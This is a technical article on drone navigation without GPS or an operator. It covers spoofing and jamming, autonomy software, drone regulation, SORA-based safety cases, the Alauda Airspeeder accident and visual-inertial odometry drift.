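# Drone Flight Without GPS or an Operator: The Navigation Software and Its Safety Case

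## What flying without satellites or an operator involves

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. Most drones find their position with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, and keep a radio link to a person on the ground who can take over. A flight is GPS-denied when the satellite position is absent, blocked or untrustworthy, whichever constellation it comes from, and unsupervised when no person can intervene, even if somebody is watching. Either condition can occur without the other. A drone inspecting a tunnel may have no satellite signal but a pilot thirty metres away, while a delivery drone may lose its radio link where satellite reception is good. When a drone has neither a satellite position nor a person who can intervene, the software on board has to find the position, detect when that position is wrong and bring the aircraft down safely, and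 somebody has to judge beforehand whether it will.

### What a drone gets from satellites and from its link

A breeze pushes a hovering drone out of place unless something corrects its position. The drone's inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, senses motion but has no fixed point to measure from, so small errors add up to a growing position error called drift. Satellite positioning (GNSS) corrects that error several times a second. The drone needs the corrected position to hold still, fly to a waypoint, stay inside a geofence (a boundary drawn in software) and return home.

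When an ordinary drone loses GPS, its inertial sensors alone can give an accurate position for about ten seconds, according to ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, a guide to one of the main open-source autopilots. After that, the drone cannot hold its horizontal position. On the aircraft covered by Freefly Systems' *Emergency Procedures*, starting up without GPS leaves the drone with no home point, so automatic return is unavailable for the whole flight, even if the signal comes back.

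The radio link carries commands to the drone and flight data back. When the link drops, the autopilot carries out an action that the operator chose in advance. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a guide for PX4, another open-source autopilot, lists options including hovering, returning home, landing and stopping the motors. By default, PX4 first hovers for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and override the action. Without an operator, the pause only gives the link a chance to recover.

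Satellite navigation and the operator serve as backups for each other. A drone that loses its link to the operator can fly home using satellite navigation. If it loses satellite signals instead, the operator can fly it back by watching it directly or using the view from its camera.

### Absent, jammed and spoofed signals

Satellite signals are unavailable underground, indoors and under some bridges, but the operator usually knows this before take-off and can plan for it. Interference is less predictable. Jamming overwhelms the signal with radio noise, so the receiver cannot lock on to the satellites. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so the receiver continues to compute a position, but the position is wrong.

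The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), airline crews tend to notice jamming at once because systems stop working, whereas a spoofed position can look normal for some time. No cockpit alert tells the crew which of the two is happening, and some effects persist after the aircraft has left the area. EASA listed 43 affected blocks of airspace for the week to 25 November 2026, including those of Warsaw, Helsinki, Tallinn, Vilnius and Riga. The list is based mainly on the position-quality data that aircraft broadcast in flight, so it is a rough guide at best to what a drone receives at treetop height.

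Software has trouble detecting a spoofed signal that shifts the reported position slowly. One of the checks that ArduPilot describes predicts each new satellite position from the previous position and velocity, and accepts the new one if it lies within 5 metres of the prediction. A sudden jump of 200 metres would fail this check. If a false signal instead drags the position sideways at 1 metre per second and the receiver updates five times a second, each update adds an error of only 20 centimetres and passes. After a minute the position is wrong by 60 metres, and the aircraft itself has moved because the autopilot has been steering to correct an error that did not exist.

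### The autonomy stack, on one short flight

The autonomy stack is the set of software layers that replace satellite navigation (GNSS) and the pilot. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) documents these layers one by one for a drone from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The drone won a German competition that required flying a 9-kilometre course without GNSS, below 25 metres, over town, forest and fields. Red flags on one-metre poles marked the waypoints, and the teams had only a printed map that placed each flag to within about 20 metres. The example below follows one leg of such a flight, from take-off to the first flag.

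The software first estimates the drone's position by starting from a known point and adding up the motion measured by cameras and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a method called visual-inertial odometry (VIO). VIO drifts, though far more slowly than an IMU alone. To remove the drift, a second module compares the shapes of nearby buildings and trees with a stored height map and computes an absolute fix, a position tied to the map. The software then has to reconcile the two positions. Suppose VIO puts the drone 100 metres along a line, the map match puts it at 88, and the goal is a flag at 200. According to the map match, the drone has 112 metres left, so the software sets a "virtual" goal at 212 in VIO's coordinates, which brings the drone to the real flag.

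Perception builds a picture of the drone's surroundings. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies data for a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The map is 60 metres on a side, moves with the drone and updates ten times a second. A separate neural network is used to find the flag. It is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

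Planning searches that local map for a route around the trees and smooths the route into a path the drone can physically fly. Control then makes the drone follow that path. In PX4's terms, a position controller compares the desired position with the estimated one, because it has no access to the true position, and outputs a tilt and a thrust. A mixer then turns these into commands for individual motors.

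Mission management selects the next task. The Czech drone switches on its flag detector when it is within 15 metres of the flag's expected position. If it finds the flag, the drone flies over it. If not, the drone flies a square search pattern, and if that also fails, it heads for the next waypoint.

A wrong position harms some of these layers more than others. Obstacle avoidance mostly still works, because the lidar measures where trees are relative to the drone. Functions that depend on a place on the map fail, including reaching the waypoint, staying inside the boundary and returning home. A flag missing from its expected spot is evidence that the position may be wrong, yet the mission logic that Werner and colleagues describe responds only by moving on. That is sensible in a competition, but a safety assessor would want the software to treat the missed flag as a sign of a possible position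 error.

A software stack that works on one aircraft may not work on another. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) points out that most existing stacks suit one body shape, one set of sensors or one kind of mission, and presents an open-source alternative meant for many kinds of flying and ground robots.

### No pilot on board, one person for many aircraft, nobody able to intervene

People use "autonomous" for three different ways of operating an aircraft with no pilot on board. In the first, a full crew on the ground flies it by hand. In the second, one person watches over many aircraft that mostly fly themselves. In the third, nobody can intervene in the flight.

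A drone that flies without satellite navigation (GNSS) can still depend on an operator. In the system described in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke, 2025), a single operator supervises several consumer drones that estimate their position and avoid obstacles without GNSS. The software runs in an app on each drone's remote control, on the ground, so if the link fails, the drone loses both its operator and its autonomy.

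The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Britain kept this wording in its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The definition doesn't depend on how capable the software is. It includes a simple drone flying a fixed route with its radio switched off, but not a far more capable one that a supervisor can redirect.

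The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended keeping this line. In its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a "flight supervisor" who overrides the system only in exceptional cases is still a remote pilot, with a pilot's responsibilities. The Commission also declined to propose a fixed maximum number of aircraft per pilot, as Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* reports. Engineers often prefer graded scales. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, has a scale from 0 to 5 for each function of the aircraft, and EASA has another for artificial intelligence. Only the top JARUS level, where the human cannot intervene in real time, resembles the legal category. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024) notes that a scale for single functions is hard to turn into a rule about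 a whole flight.

A flight that begins with a pilot and then loses one is hard to classify. Under *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, a pre-programmed emergency procedure such as flying home after a lost link does not make the operation autonomous. If the drone instead carries on with its mission, the flight can be unsupervised in practice, with nobody able to help, but its legal status is unclear because the regulation does not cover switching between piloted and autonomous phases. The Law Commission found too little information to recommend a general change. It asked only that, if the Government permits such switching, the law should state the conditions and who is responsible before, during and after.

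### Why losing both is harder than losing either

The table shows how a multirotor responds in each case, based on PX4's settings. The last row is an inference from the conditions that trigger PX4's position-loss response.

| Satellite position | Person on the link | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Carries out the preset action, often a return home |
| Lost | Yes, flying in Position mode | Holds its height while the pilot steers by eye |
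| Lost | No | Returns home if it has a global position from another source; otherwise lands using a local position; with neither, descends |
| False but plausible | No | May carry on as normal, in the wrong place |

In the third row, each fallback needs less information than the one before. The last is a descent with no position estimate, so the wind determines where the drone lands. The case in the fourth row is worse because PX4 may not detect the problem. PX4 declares the position lost when the relevant sensor data stop arriving or the estimated error grows too large, and a smooth false signal may cause neither.

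Someone watching the aircraft or its video can catch a position error by comparing the reported position with landmarks, such as a church tower that should be on the left. Autopilot designers rely on this. After a long GPS fault, one of ArduPilot's filters lets the aircraft drift at 1 metre per second while it returns to the satellite position, a rate the developers chose to give the operator time to react. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the default response to a failed position estimate is a landing in which the pilot still controls the tilt. When Freefly found that a software version could make the aircraft drop out of its GPS modes for no good reason, the interim remedy in Freefly Systems' *Astro SB010* was to watch closely, be ready to take control, and avoid flights beyond the pilot's sight until a patch arrived. All these measures weaken when there is no operator, including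 those that nobody had thought of as depending on a person.

A human operator is an imperfect safeguard. In April 2006 a Predator B patrolling the Arizona border crashed within 100 yards of a house. According to SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), the official finding was that the remote pilot skipped a checklist while switching consoles and accidentally shut off the fuel. Satellite navigation played no part, but the aircraft was soon flying unsupervised. To save battery power, it shut down its satellite link, so no one could correct the error. It also shut down its transponder, the device that identifies it to controllers. The pilot expected it to fly a pre-programmed route, but that route did not match the one the authorities had approved, and the controllers did not know it.

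The traditional method of approval also has a gap. In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) observe that the usual failure analysis checks whether each function of an aircraft works when it should. It barely covers the decisions a pilot makes, because nobody certifies those as part of a crewed aircraft. Once communication fails, the software has to make these decisions, so they need separate evidence.

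### What a safety case is

That evidence goes into a safety case. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and defence equipment used safety cases well before most of aviation did. Approval in aviation has more often meant complying with a prescribed list of objectives and processes. A safety case has to include the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which gives an assessor a specific argument to challenge.

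For the claim that a drone stays inside its corridor, the bare skeleton could look like this:

1. Claim: the aircraft stays inside its corridor for the whole flight, in the stated terrain, weather and interference.
2. Argument: it does so if its planned path keeps further from the edge than the position error, the path-following error and the stopping distance added together.
3. Evidence on position: test flights against an independent reference measure the position error.
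4. Evidence on control: flights in the strongest permitted wind measure the path-following error and the stopping distance.
5. Evidence on detection: tests with deliberately falsified positions show that the aircraft detects an excessive error and ends the flight before it reaches the edge.

Line 2 is the sum of the stopping distance and the allowances for position error and path-following error. PX4 gives the nominal stopping distance of a multirotor as v²/2a, where v is speed and a is braking deceleration, so a drone that flies at 12 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop. With 10 metres added for position error and 2 for path-following error, the path must stay at least 36 metres from the edge. In a corridor 100 metres wide, the path can therefore run up to 14 metres to either side of the centre line.

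If the gentle spoof happens in the same corridor, the drone is 60 metres off the centre line after a minute, 10 metres outside the corridor, while its software computes a position on the centre line. The geofence does not trigger, because it compares the boundary with that same computed position. Mathematical proof does not help either. Denney and colleagues carried their argument for one unmanned aircraft down to the calculations that move its ailerons, and generated the lowest part of that argument from formal proofs, but such a proof covers the calculation, not a false position fed into it. On an ordinary flight, line 5 could have read "the pilot sees the aircraft leaving the corridor and takes over".

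## Setting the limits of the flight and the safety target

A claim that a drone stays inside its corridor means little unless the developer specifies the conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer claims the system works, covering terrain, weather, light, height and interference. A drone that navigates by camera may work over farmland at noon but lose track of its position over fresh snow. If the safety case doesn't mention snow, an assessor can't tell whether the test evidence covers it.

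### Writing down the operational design domain

European regulators use a method called SORA for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full aircraft certification. One of the objectives in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) is that environmental conditions should be "defined, measurable and adhered to". "Measurable" causes the most trouble in unsupervised flight. A pilot who sees fog coming can turn back. With nobody able to intervene, either the aircraft measures the condition itself or the operator settles it before take-off, with enough margin to last the whole flight. Part of the domain for a small camera-navigated drone could look like this, with invented values:

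| Condition | Limit | How the limit is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Landing at least 30 minutes before sunset | Clock and flight plan |
| Wind | Up to 10 m/s at flight height | Forecast, then the aircraft's own estimate from its tilt |
| Ground | Fields, hedges and roads; no snow, no wide water | Current map and a snow report before take-off |
| Height | 40 to 80 m above the ground | Downward-facing laser |
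| Interference | Satellite position absent or false at any time | No check, because the limit already assumes the worst |

The last row allows for interference throughout the flight because the operator cannot rule it out.

The domain also has limits in space. In the earlier example of a 100-metre corridor, the drone has a 24-metre stopping distance and a 12-metre allowance for errors. JARUS calls the space for normal flight, including the 12-metre allowance, the flight geography. The outer 24 metres on each side are the contingency volume, where the drone must already be stopping or turning back. Beyond that is a ground risk buffer, where a drone that falls at the edge should land. A common starting rule is to make the buffer as wide as the flight height.

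The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer and is where a runaway drone could come down. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. The assessor then has to know who lives within 5 kilometres of the strip needed for the planned flight, even though that strip may be only a couple of hundred metres wide.

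### From a list of hazards to a number for each

*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai) identifies two primary hazards common to all small-drone operations: hitting an aircraft that carries people, and hitting people or structures on the ground. The list should also include leaving the corridor and descending out of control, as events that lead to those collisions.

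Operations with the same list can carry very different risks. Clothier and colleagues compare NASA flight trials in California's Central Valley with pipeline inspection in rural Queensland. The Californian site had small airports nearby and crop-spraying aircraft whose known routes crossed it, so the drone was more likely to meet another aircraft there. The Queensland drone was heavier and flew higher, so it was more likely to kill anyone it hit. A crash there could also start a forest fire.

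JARUS sets its safety targets for people not involved in the flight to match the risk that crewed aviation already poses to them. On the ground, the target is less than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft, and less than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

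A short calculation connects the ground target to the drone. Multiply the crash rate by the number of people per square metre and by the area that the crashing drone sweeps:

- The drone crashes once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour.
- The corridor has 100 people per square kilometre, or 0.0001 per square metre.
- The impact area is 10 square metres, so an average crash strikes 0.001 people.
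- The expected number of people struck is 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

The result is ten times better than the target, even if everyone struck dies. It also ignores shelter, although many people would be indoors.

Now suppose that the drone also has a 10⁻³ chance per hour of straying without detecting it and crashing in a town of 5,000 people per square kilometre. Each such crash strikes 0.05 people on average, so the expected number of people struck is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 500 times the figure for crashes in the corridor and 50 times the target. Almost all the risk comes from the navigation error, so making the motors and batteries ten times more reliable would lower the total by less than 0.2 per cent.

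The example assumes that every stray flight ends in the town. If the town covers only a tenth of the land where a stray drone could crash, and the rest is as empty as the corridor, the figure falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still six times the target.

Run backwards, the calculation gives targets for the events that lead to harm. Here the ground target is split equally between crashes inside the corridor and undetected strays that end in the town:

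| Hazard | Target per flight hour | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Killing someone on the ground | 10⁻⁶ | JARUS |
| Hitting a crewed aircraft | 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹ in mainly controlled airspace | JARUS |
| Uncontrolled descent in the corridor | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Half the ground target ÷ 0.001 people per crash |
| Leaving the corridor undetected and crashing in the town | 10⁻⁵ | Half the ground target ÷ 0.05 people per crash |

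The example drone comfortably meets the target for uncontrolled descent, but it strays 100 times as often as allowed. Its developer has to show that it strays no more than once in 100,000 hours, which is far more flying than most test programmes include.

### Bow-ties and structured arguments

A rate like that depends on several safety measures, and a bow-tie diagram shows how they are meant to work together. The "top event", the moment when control is lost, is in the middle. Lines connect it to the threats that could cause it, on the left, and to its consequences, on the right. Barriers on the left-hand lines prevent the top event, and those on the right-hand lines limit the harm if it happens.

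In the bow-tie that Clothier and colleagues drew for the Californian trials, the top event is a loss of safe separation between a drone and a crewed aircraft. The two threats are the drone leaving its allotted airspace and an aircraft entering it, and the consequence is a mid-air collision. One barrier against an intruding aircraft is an independent means of aborting the flight, while emergency procedures cover a drone that leaves its airspace.

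A bow-tie diagram shows which barriers exist but not whether they work. NASA's Risk Informed Safety Case, the approach that Clothier and colleagues describe, therefore pairs bow-ties with structured arguments, which break each claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. For example, the evidence for a claim about mid-air collisions can include a test report for one radio. The argument has five levels: the whole operation, the risks attached to each hazard, a single chain of events, a barrier, and the individual controls within it.

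A diamond marks an unfinished part of the safety case. In an example about a drone battery, the branch on short circuits ends in an analysis, but the branch on overheating ends in a diamond because nobody has supplied the evidence yet. Another branch relies on backup batteries and states the assumption that the batteries fail independently.

The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more for navigation. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If both use the same position estimate, a single false position can defeat them together, and the joint failure rate may be close to one in 100. For example, a geofence and an automatic flight termination that triggers at the geofence act as a single barrier against a spoofed position, even if a bow-tie diagram shows them as two.

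The hazard log in Denney and Pai's *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* shows where such assumptions matter. It covers an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1,000 pounds and grades each risk with a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. Breaching the boundary starts at 2B, a high risk, and drops to 2E, a low one, with geofencing, automatic flight termination and other controls. Crashing into ground where people may be goes from 1C to 1E. In every published row, the severity stays the same and the likelihood falls to E. The whole reduction in risk therefore depends on the hazards being as rare as claimed, and an assessor should look for the evidence supporting each likelihood grade.

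Clothier and colleagues acknowledge that bow-ties assess risk mostly qualitatively. Analysts can add a simple numerical model, but it loses accuracy and leaves more uncertainty in the answer.

### How SORA sorts ground and air risk

SORA replaces most of this arithmetic with tables. EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM* adds the 2024 edition, version 2.5, to the guidance for the European drone regulation.

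The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the most densely populated part of the area beneath it, including the buffer. A drone up to 1 metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second is in class 4 when it flies above an area with 100 people per square kilometre. Each step up the population scale adds one class and means roughly ten times the risk. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute, or by showing that people will be sheltered indoors. If the class is still above 7 after these reductions, the flight falls outside SORA.

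The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are hardly ever present, to d, where they are common. A second table combines the air and ground classes into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which sets how much the operator has to prove. Ground class 4 with air class b gives SAIL III, but air class d gives SAIL VI even with the lowest ground class.

The SAIL then sets the required "robustness" for 17 safety objectives. Robustness combines how well a measure reduces risk with the level of assurance that it does, and the grade is the lower of the two. An excellent geofence supported only by the operator's declaration therefore has low robustness. In general, low assurance means the applicant declares compliance, medium means the applicant supplies evidence such as test data, and high means a competent third party has checked compliance.

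At SAIL III, the objective for system safety and reliability applies only at low robustness, and the operator does not have to show that essential components follow an airworthiness design standard. This may be proportionate for many flights, but an assessor would have good reason to ask for more for the drone in the worked example, because its risk comes almost entirely from undetected navigation errors.

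SORA deals with runaway drones separately, through "containment" requirements based on the adjacent area. In an example from JARUS, a 2.5-metre drone at SAIL III flying beside land with an average of 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre needs only low containment, provided that people there count as sheltered and no very large outdoor crowd is close by. SORA uses the average density because it assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. That assumption is reasonable for a jammed control surface but much less so for spoofing, where the person transmitting the false signal may choose the direction. If the only town lies to the east, the assessor should also work out what happens if every runaway drone flies east.

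JARUS intends SORA for every level of automation, but the method relies heavily on a crew. Under SORA, an operation is "in control" when the remote crew can manage the situation, and six of the 17 objectives concern crew members or human error. An applicant for an unsupervised flight has to work out what replaces each of these.

SORA and similar approval routes specify the level of safety an operation must reach, but they do not prescribe how to develop and verify the drone's system and software, as Aniculaesei (2026) points out in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A completed SORA can therefore require reliable navigation without containing the argument that the navigation is reliable.

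### The Alauda Airspeeder accident

On 4 July 2019 an Australian company, Alauda, demonstrated a 95-kilogram racing drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone, the Airspeeder Mk II, was a quadcopter 3 metres long, a three-quarter-scale version of a planned aircraft that would carry a person. It had no satellite receiver and no return-to-home function. About 200 guests were watching, most of them from a roof terrace, and some 35,000 people were at an event about a mile away.

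Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the flight from video because the drone carried no recorder. According to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off, when the drone levelled off without a command. He told the colleague beside him, who operated the kill switch, but it had no effect.

The drone's designers had programmed it to level itself and hold the last throttle setting if it lost the radio link. The link failed during a climbing turn, so the drone climbed, initially at about 2,000 feet per minute. It rose for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then the battery ran down and the drone fell into a wheat field, 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its permitted area. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy.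 A 5-kilogram object dropped from 3 metres has about 140 joules and can kill. Nobody was hurt, partly because the wind was light and did not carry the drone over Chichester.

To trigger the kill switch, the crew had to type a command into a laptop, which sent it through a bare circuit board hanging from a USB cable. The signal was meant to open a relay on the drone and cut power to the flight controller. If the switch lost power or its radio link, the relay stayed closed and the drone kept flying. The link was one-way, so the crew could not tell in flight whether it was still connected. They had tested the switch before take-off, but their survey of radio reception around the site covered only the pilot's control link.

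Investigators could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, but they thought the likely cause was radio interference or a fault in the onboard control system. The pilot's transmitter was running at a hundredth of the power used on earlier flights in Australia. The control box had also come from a second Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected it in detail.

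### How an unsupported claim shows itself on paper

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had approved the flights based on a three-volume safety case that Alauda submitted. Several claims in the safety case contained clues that a reader could have followed up without seeing the drone.

| Claim in the safety case | Clue on paper | What the AAIB found |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link failure is "improbable" | No failure rate or source | The operator did not know the failure rates of the flight controller's components |
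| Without pilot input, the drone gradually loses height and crash-lands | No time or distance | It loses height only once the battery is empty, after up to 8 minutes |
| The design has a "huge level" of redundancy | Another volume lists five single points of failure | Losing one propeller made the drone uncontrollable |
| In a fly-away, the crew can use return-to-home | The system description includes no such function | The drone had no such function |
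| The drone passed the Australian regulator's airworthiness assessment | The claim rests on another body's approval | The regulator had made no specific assessment |
| The radio has a range of 40 km | Other passages give 2 km and 10 km | The operator had never flown at the low power used at Goodwood before that week |

The hazard list had more serious gaps. Of its 22 entries, 16 were potentially catastrophic, but none covered a fly-away or a failure of the kill switch, which the list named as a safeguard against radio failure. Two entries covered collisions with other drones, although no others were due to fly. A reader can find gaps like the missing kill switch entry by checking that each safeguard's failure has its own entry.

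The 45-metre safety buffer depended on an unstated assumption that the crew would react almost at once. A drone that loses power at the permitted speed of 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres hits the ground about 2 seconds later, after travelling another 22 metres. That left the crew 2.1 seconds to notice a problem, speak to each other and type the command. At 16.7 metres per second, which the safety case gave elsewhere as the display speed, they had 0.7 seconds. The drone in fact reached 25 metres per second. At that speed, if the crew took 2 seconds to react, it would have travelled about 100 metres before hitting the ground, further than the 75 metres between the display area and the spectators. The site map was also out of date. It came from a 2015 image, and the runway that marked the edge of the display area had since been narrowed by 15 metres.

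The CAA had noticed that the drone lacked redundancy and depended on the kill switch, and had limited its speed, height and area of flight in response. It approved the flights without inspecting the drone or meeting the operator. When it asked the Australian regulator about the earlier approvals, that regulator wanted Alauda's permission before releasing anything, and the CAA went ahead on Alauda's information alone.

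Afterwards, the CAA told investigators that it was unlikely to accept another safety feature that needs a radio signal to trigger it, and that it would accept only systems that fail safe or activate when the link drops (AAIB, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II*, 2025). The AAIB had also recommended that the CAA require and review radio surveys from operators who rely on such links. The CAA instead issued guidance on keeping records, which the AAIB judged "Not Adequate" because it does not require an independent review of the surveys before the flight.

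An assessor can read a navigation claim in the same way. For example, "If the drone loses its position, it lands safely" gives no figure for how large the error must be before the drone detects it, how long detection takes or how far the drone travels in that time. It also leaves out the case in which the drone never detects the error. A test in which somebody switched off the satellite receiver supports a claim about a missing signal, but not about a false one.

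## Tracking motion with inertial sensors and cameras

Without satellites, the software estimates the drone's position by dead reckoning, starting from a known point and adding up every movement since. Nobody can jam this method, because it uses no radio signal, but the estimate drifts as small errors add up.

### Why inertial errors grow so quickly

Software adds up the acceleration measured by the accelerometers in an inertial measurement unit (IMU) over time to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get position. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, of b, the velocity is wrong by bt after t seconds and the position by ½bt². A bias of 1 milli-g, a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, makes the position wrong by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

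Gyroscopes measure rotation, and their errors cause position errors because the software mishandles gravity as a result. Accelerometer readings combine gravity with motion, so the software has to know which way is down to subtract gravity. A gyroscope bias of w tilts the computed direction by an angle wt after time t. The software then counts part of gravity, roughly g × wt, as sideways acceleration, and integrating that twice gives a position error of gwt³/6.

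| Constant bias | Error after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer, 1 milli-g | 0.5 m | 18 m | 1.8 km |
| Gyroscope, 10 degrees per hour | 0.08 m | 17 m | 17 km |

The gyroscope error is smaller at first but ends up ten times larger. After one minute, the computed direction of "down" is off by only a sixth of a degree.

Cheap sensors can have larger biases. A bias of 10 milli-g produces a 5-metre position error in ten seconds, which is consistent with the figure in ArduPilot's guide of about ten seconds of usable position after GPS is lost. Software can measure a steady bias while the drone sits on the ground and subtract it, but part of the bias changes in flight, for instance as the sensor warms up.

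### Visual-inertial odometry, step by step

Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) corrects the inertial estimate many times a second using a camera's view of the ground, which normally stays still. Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram NASA helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, used software of this kind. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, lists the helicopter's sensors as an IMU, a laser rangefinder and a downward-looking black-and-white camera, all of a kind made for phones and light drones.

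The software first picks features, which are small patches of ground that it can find again. It looks for corners, where a pixel differs sharply in brightness from an arc of pixels around it. Straight edges are less useful because patches along an edge look alike. Ingenuity's software divided the picture into nine tiles and kept the 28 corners with the highest contrast in each, which spread up to 252 features across the view.

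It then searches for the same patches in later pictures, shifting each one in whichever direction reduces the difference in brightness. This works only if the search starts close to the right place, so the software uses the gyroscopes to calculate how far the helicopter's rotation has moved each patch in the picture. It also searches a quarter-size copy of the picture before the half-size and full-size versions. To remove the remaining wrong matches, a method called RANSAC calculates the motion implied by a few matches, repeats this with other small sets, keeps the motion that fits the most matches, and discards the rest.

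Ingenuity's camera took 30 pictures a second, and its navigation filter received inertial data 500 times a second, or about 17 readings per picture. The software adds up these readings to predict where each patch should appear in the next picture. If the patches appear two pixels to the left of the prediction, the helicopter has probably moved or tilted slightly more than the inertial data indicated.

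An extended Kalman filter uses that mismatch to correct its estimates of several quantities. It also tracks the uncertainty in each estimate and adjusts the uncertain ones most. Ingenuity's filter tracked 21 numbers: three each for position, velocity, orientation, accelerometer bias and gyroscope bias, and six for the camera's position and orientation when it took the reference picture. Estimating the biases lets the filter use camera images to recalibrate the IMU during flight.

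Other VIO systems use an optimiser, which keeps a window of recent pictures and adjusts all their positions together to minimise the total mismatch, whereas a filter corrects only the latest estimate. Optimisers are often more accurate but need more computation.

Pictures from a single camera don't give the scale of the drone's motion. If the ground slides past by a tenth of the picture's width, the drone may have moved 1 metre at a height of 10 metres or 2 metres at a height of 20. Ingenuity got its scale from the laser rangefinder and from an assumption that every feature lay on a plane of known slope. Many drones on Earth get it from the accelerometers. When the drone speeds up, the accelerometers measure the change in metres per second squared, and only one scale makes the motion in the pictures match that measurement. At constant speed there is no change to compare, so a long, straight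 cruise is a poor time to estimate scale. Engineers call a quantity "unobservable" when the sensors cannot determine it during a particular motion. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, has since tested a form of VIO that adds a laser rangefinder to address this problem.

### How much drift remains

VIO measures a drone's movement between two pictures, not its absolute position. When the features in Ingenuity's reference picture left the view, the software chose a new reference picture, and any error in the estimated position at that moment carried over. The laser limited the height error, and gravity gave some reference for tilt. Grip and colleagues acknowledge that horizontal position and heading had no outside reference. Heading errors matter more on long flights, because a drone whose heading is wrong by one degree ends up about 17 metres to the side for every kilometre it flies,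 even if it measures distance perfectly.

Software can measure drift early in a flight and subtract it later, but the correction works only over short stretches. *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026) describes software that does this for a drone that reached the final of a race. The software compares VIO with landmarks that the camera detects, and estimates both the drift and how fast it is changing. Once the landmarks are out of view, the estimated rate is accurate for only a short time, which is enough for a race course but not for an hour-long flight over forest.

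*A Map-based Localization System for Ingenuity using Deep Image Matching* (Georgakis, Pisanti and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent source for drift as a percentage of distance flown. It reports that Ingenuity drifted by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the terrain, on flights of up to about 700 metres. At the same rates, the error on a 50-kilometre flight would be 1 to 6 kilometres.

That range is an extrapolation from flights about a seventieth as long. The real error could be smaller, because random errors partly cancel out, or larger, because a heading error can keep growing. Ingenuity's designers gave up accuracy for robustness, so a newer system on Earth may well be more accurate. Its developer would have to show that with flights over the intended terrain.

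Other published figures are hard to use for this purpose. *Deep Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (Izadbakhsh and Khademi, 2026) reports a mean translation error of 0.089 metres for a neural network that estimates motion from images and inertial data. The network predicts motion one step at a time, so the figure is of little use for a long flight unless the reader also knows the distance covered in each step and how the errors add up.

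The corridor in the earlier example allowed 10 metres for position error. At 2 per cent drift, the drone uses up that allowance after 500 metres, and at 12 per cent after about 80. To stay within it for 50 kilometres, the drone would need to keep drift to 0.02 per cent or less. VIO alone is therefore very unlikely to support a long flight in a narrow corridor, which is why Werner and colleagues corrected their VIO estimates against a height map.

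### What breaks the tracking

The percentages also apply only if tracking works throughout the flight. The table lists conditions that can stop or corrupt tracking, most of which follow from the steps above.

| Condition | What goes wrong | What it looks like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bland ground, such as sand or fresh snow | Few corners have enough contrast | The number of tracked features falls and the filter's uncertainty grows |
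| Water | Waves and glints move by themselves | Many features, but short tracks and many rejected matches |
| Motion blur | Corners smear during fast turns or low passes | The feature count dips in each turn and then recovers |
| Darkness | Pictures become noisy, and long exposures smear them | Exposure and gain reach their limits as the feature count falls |
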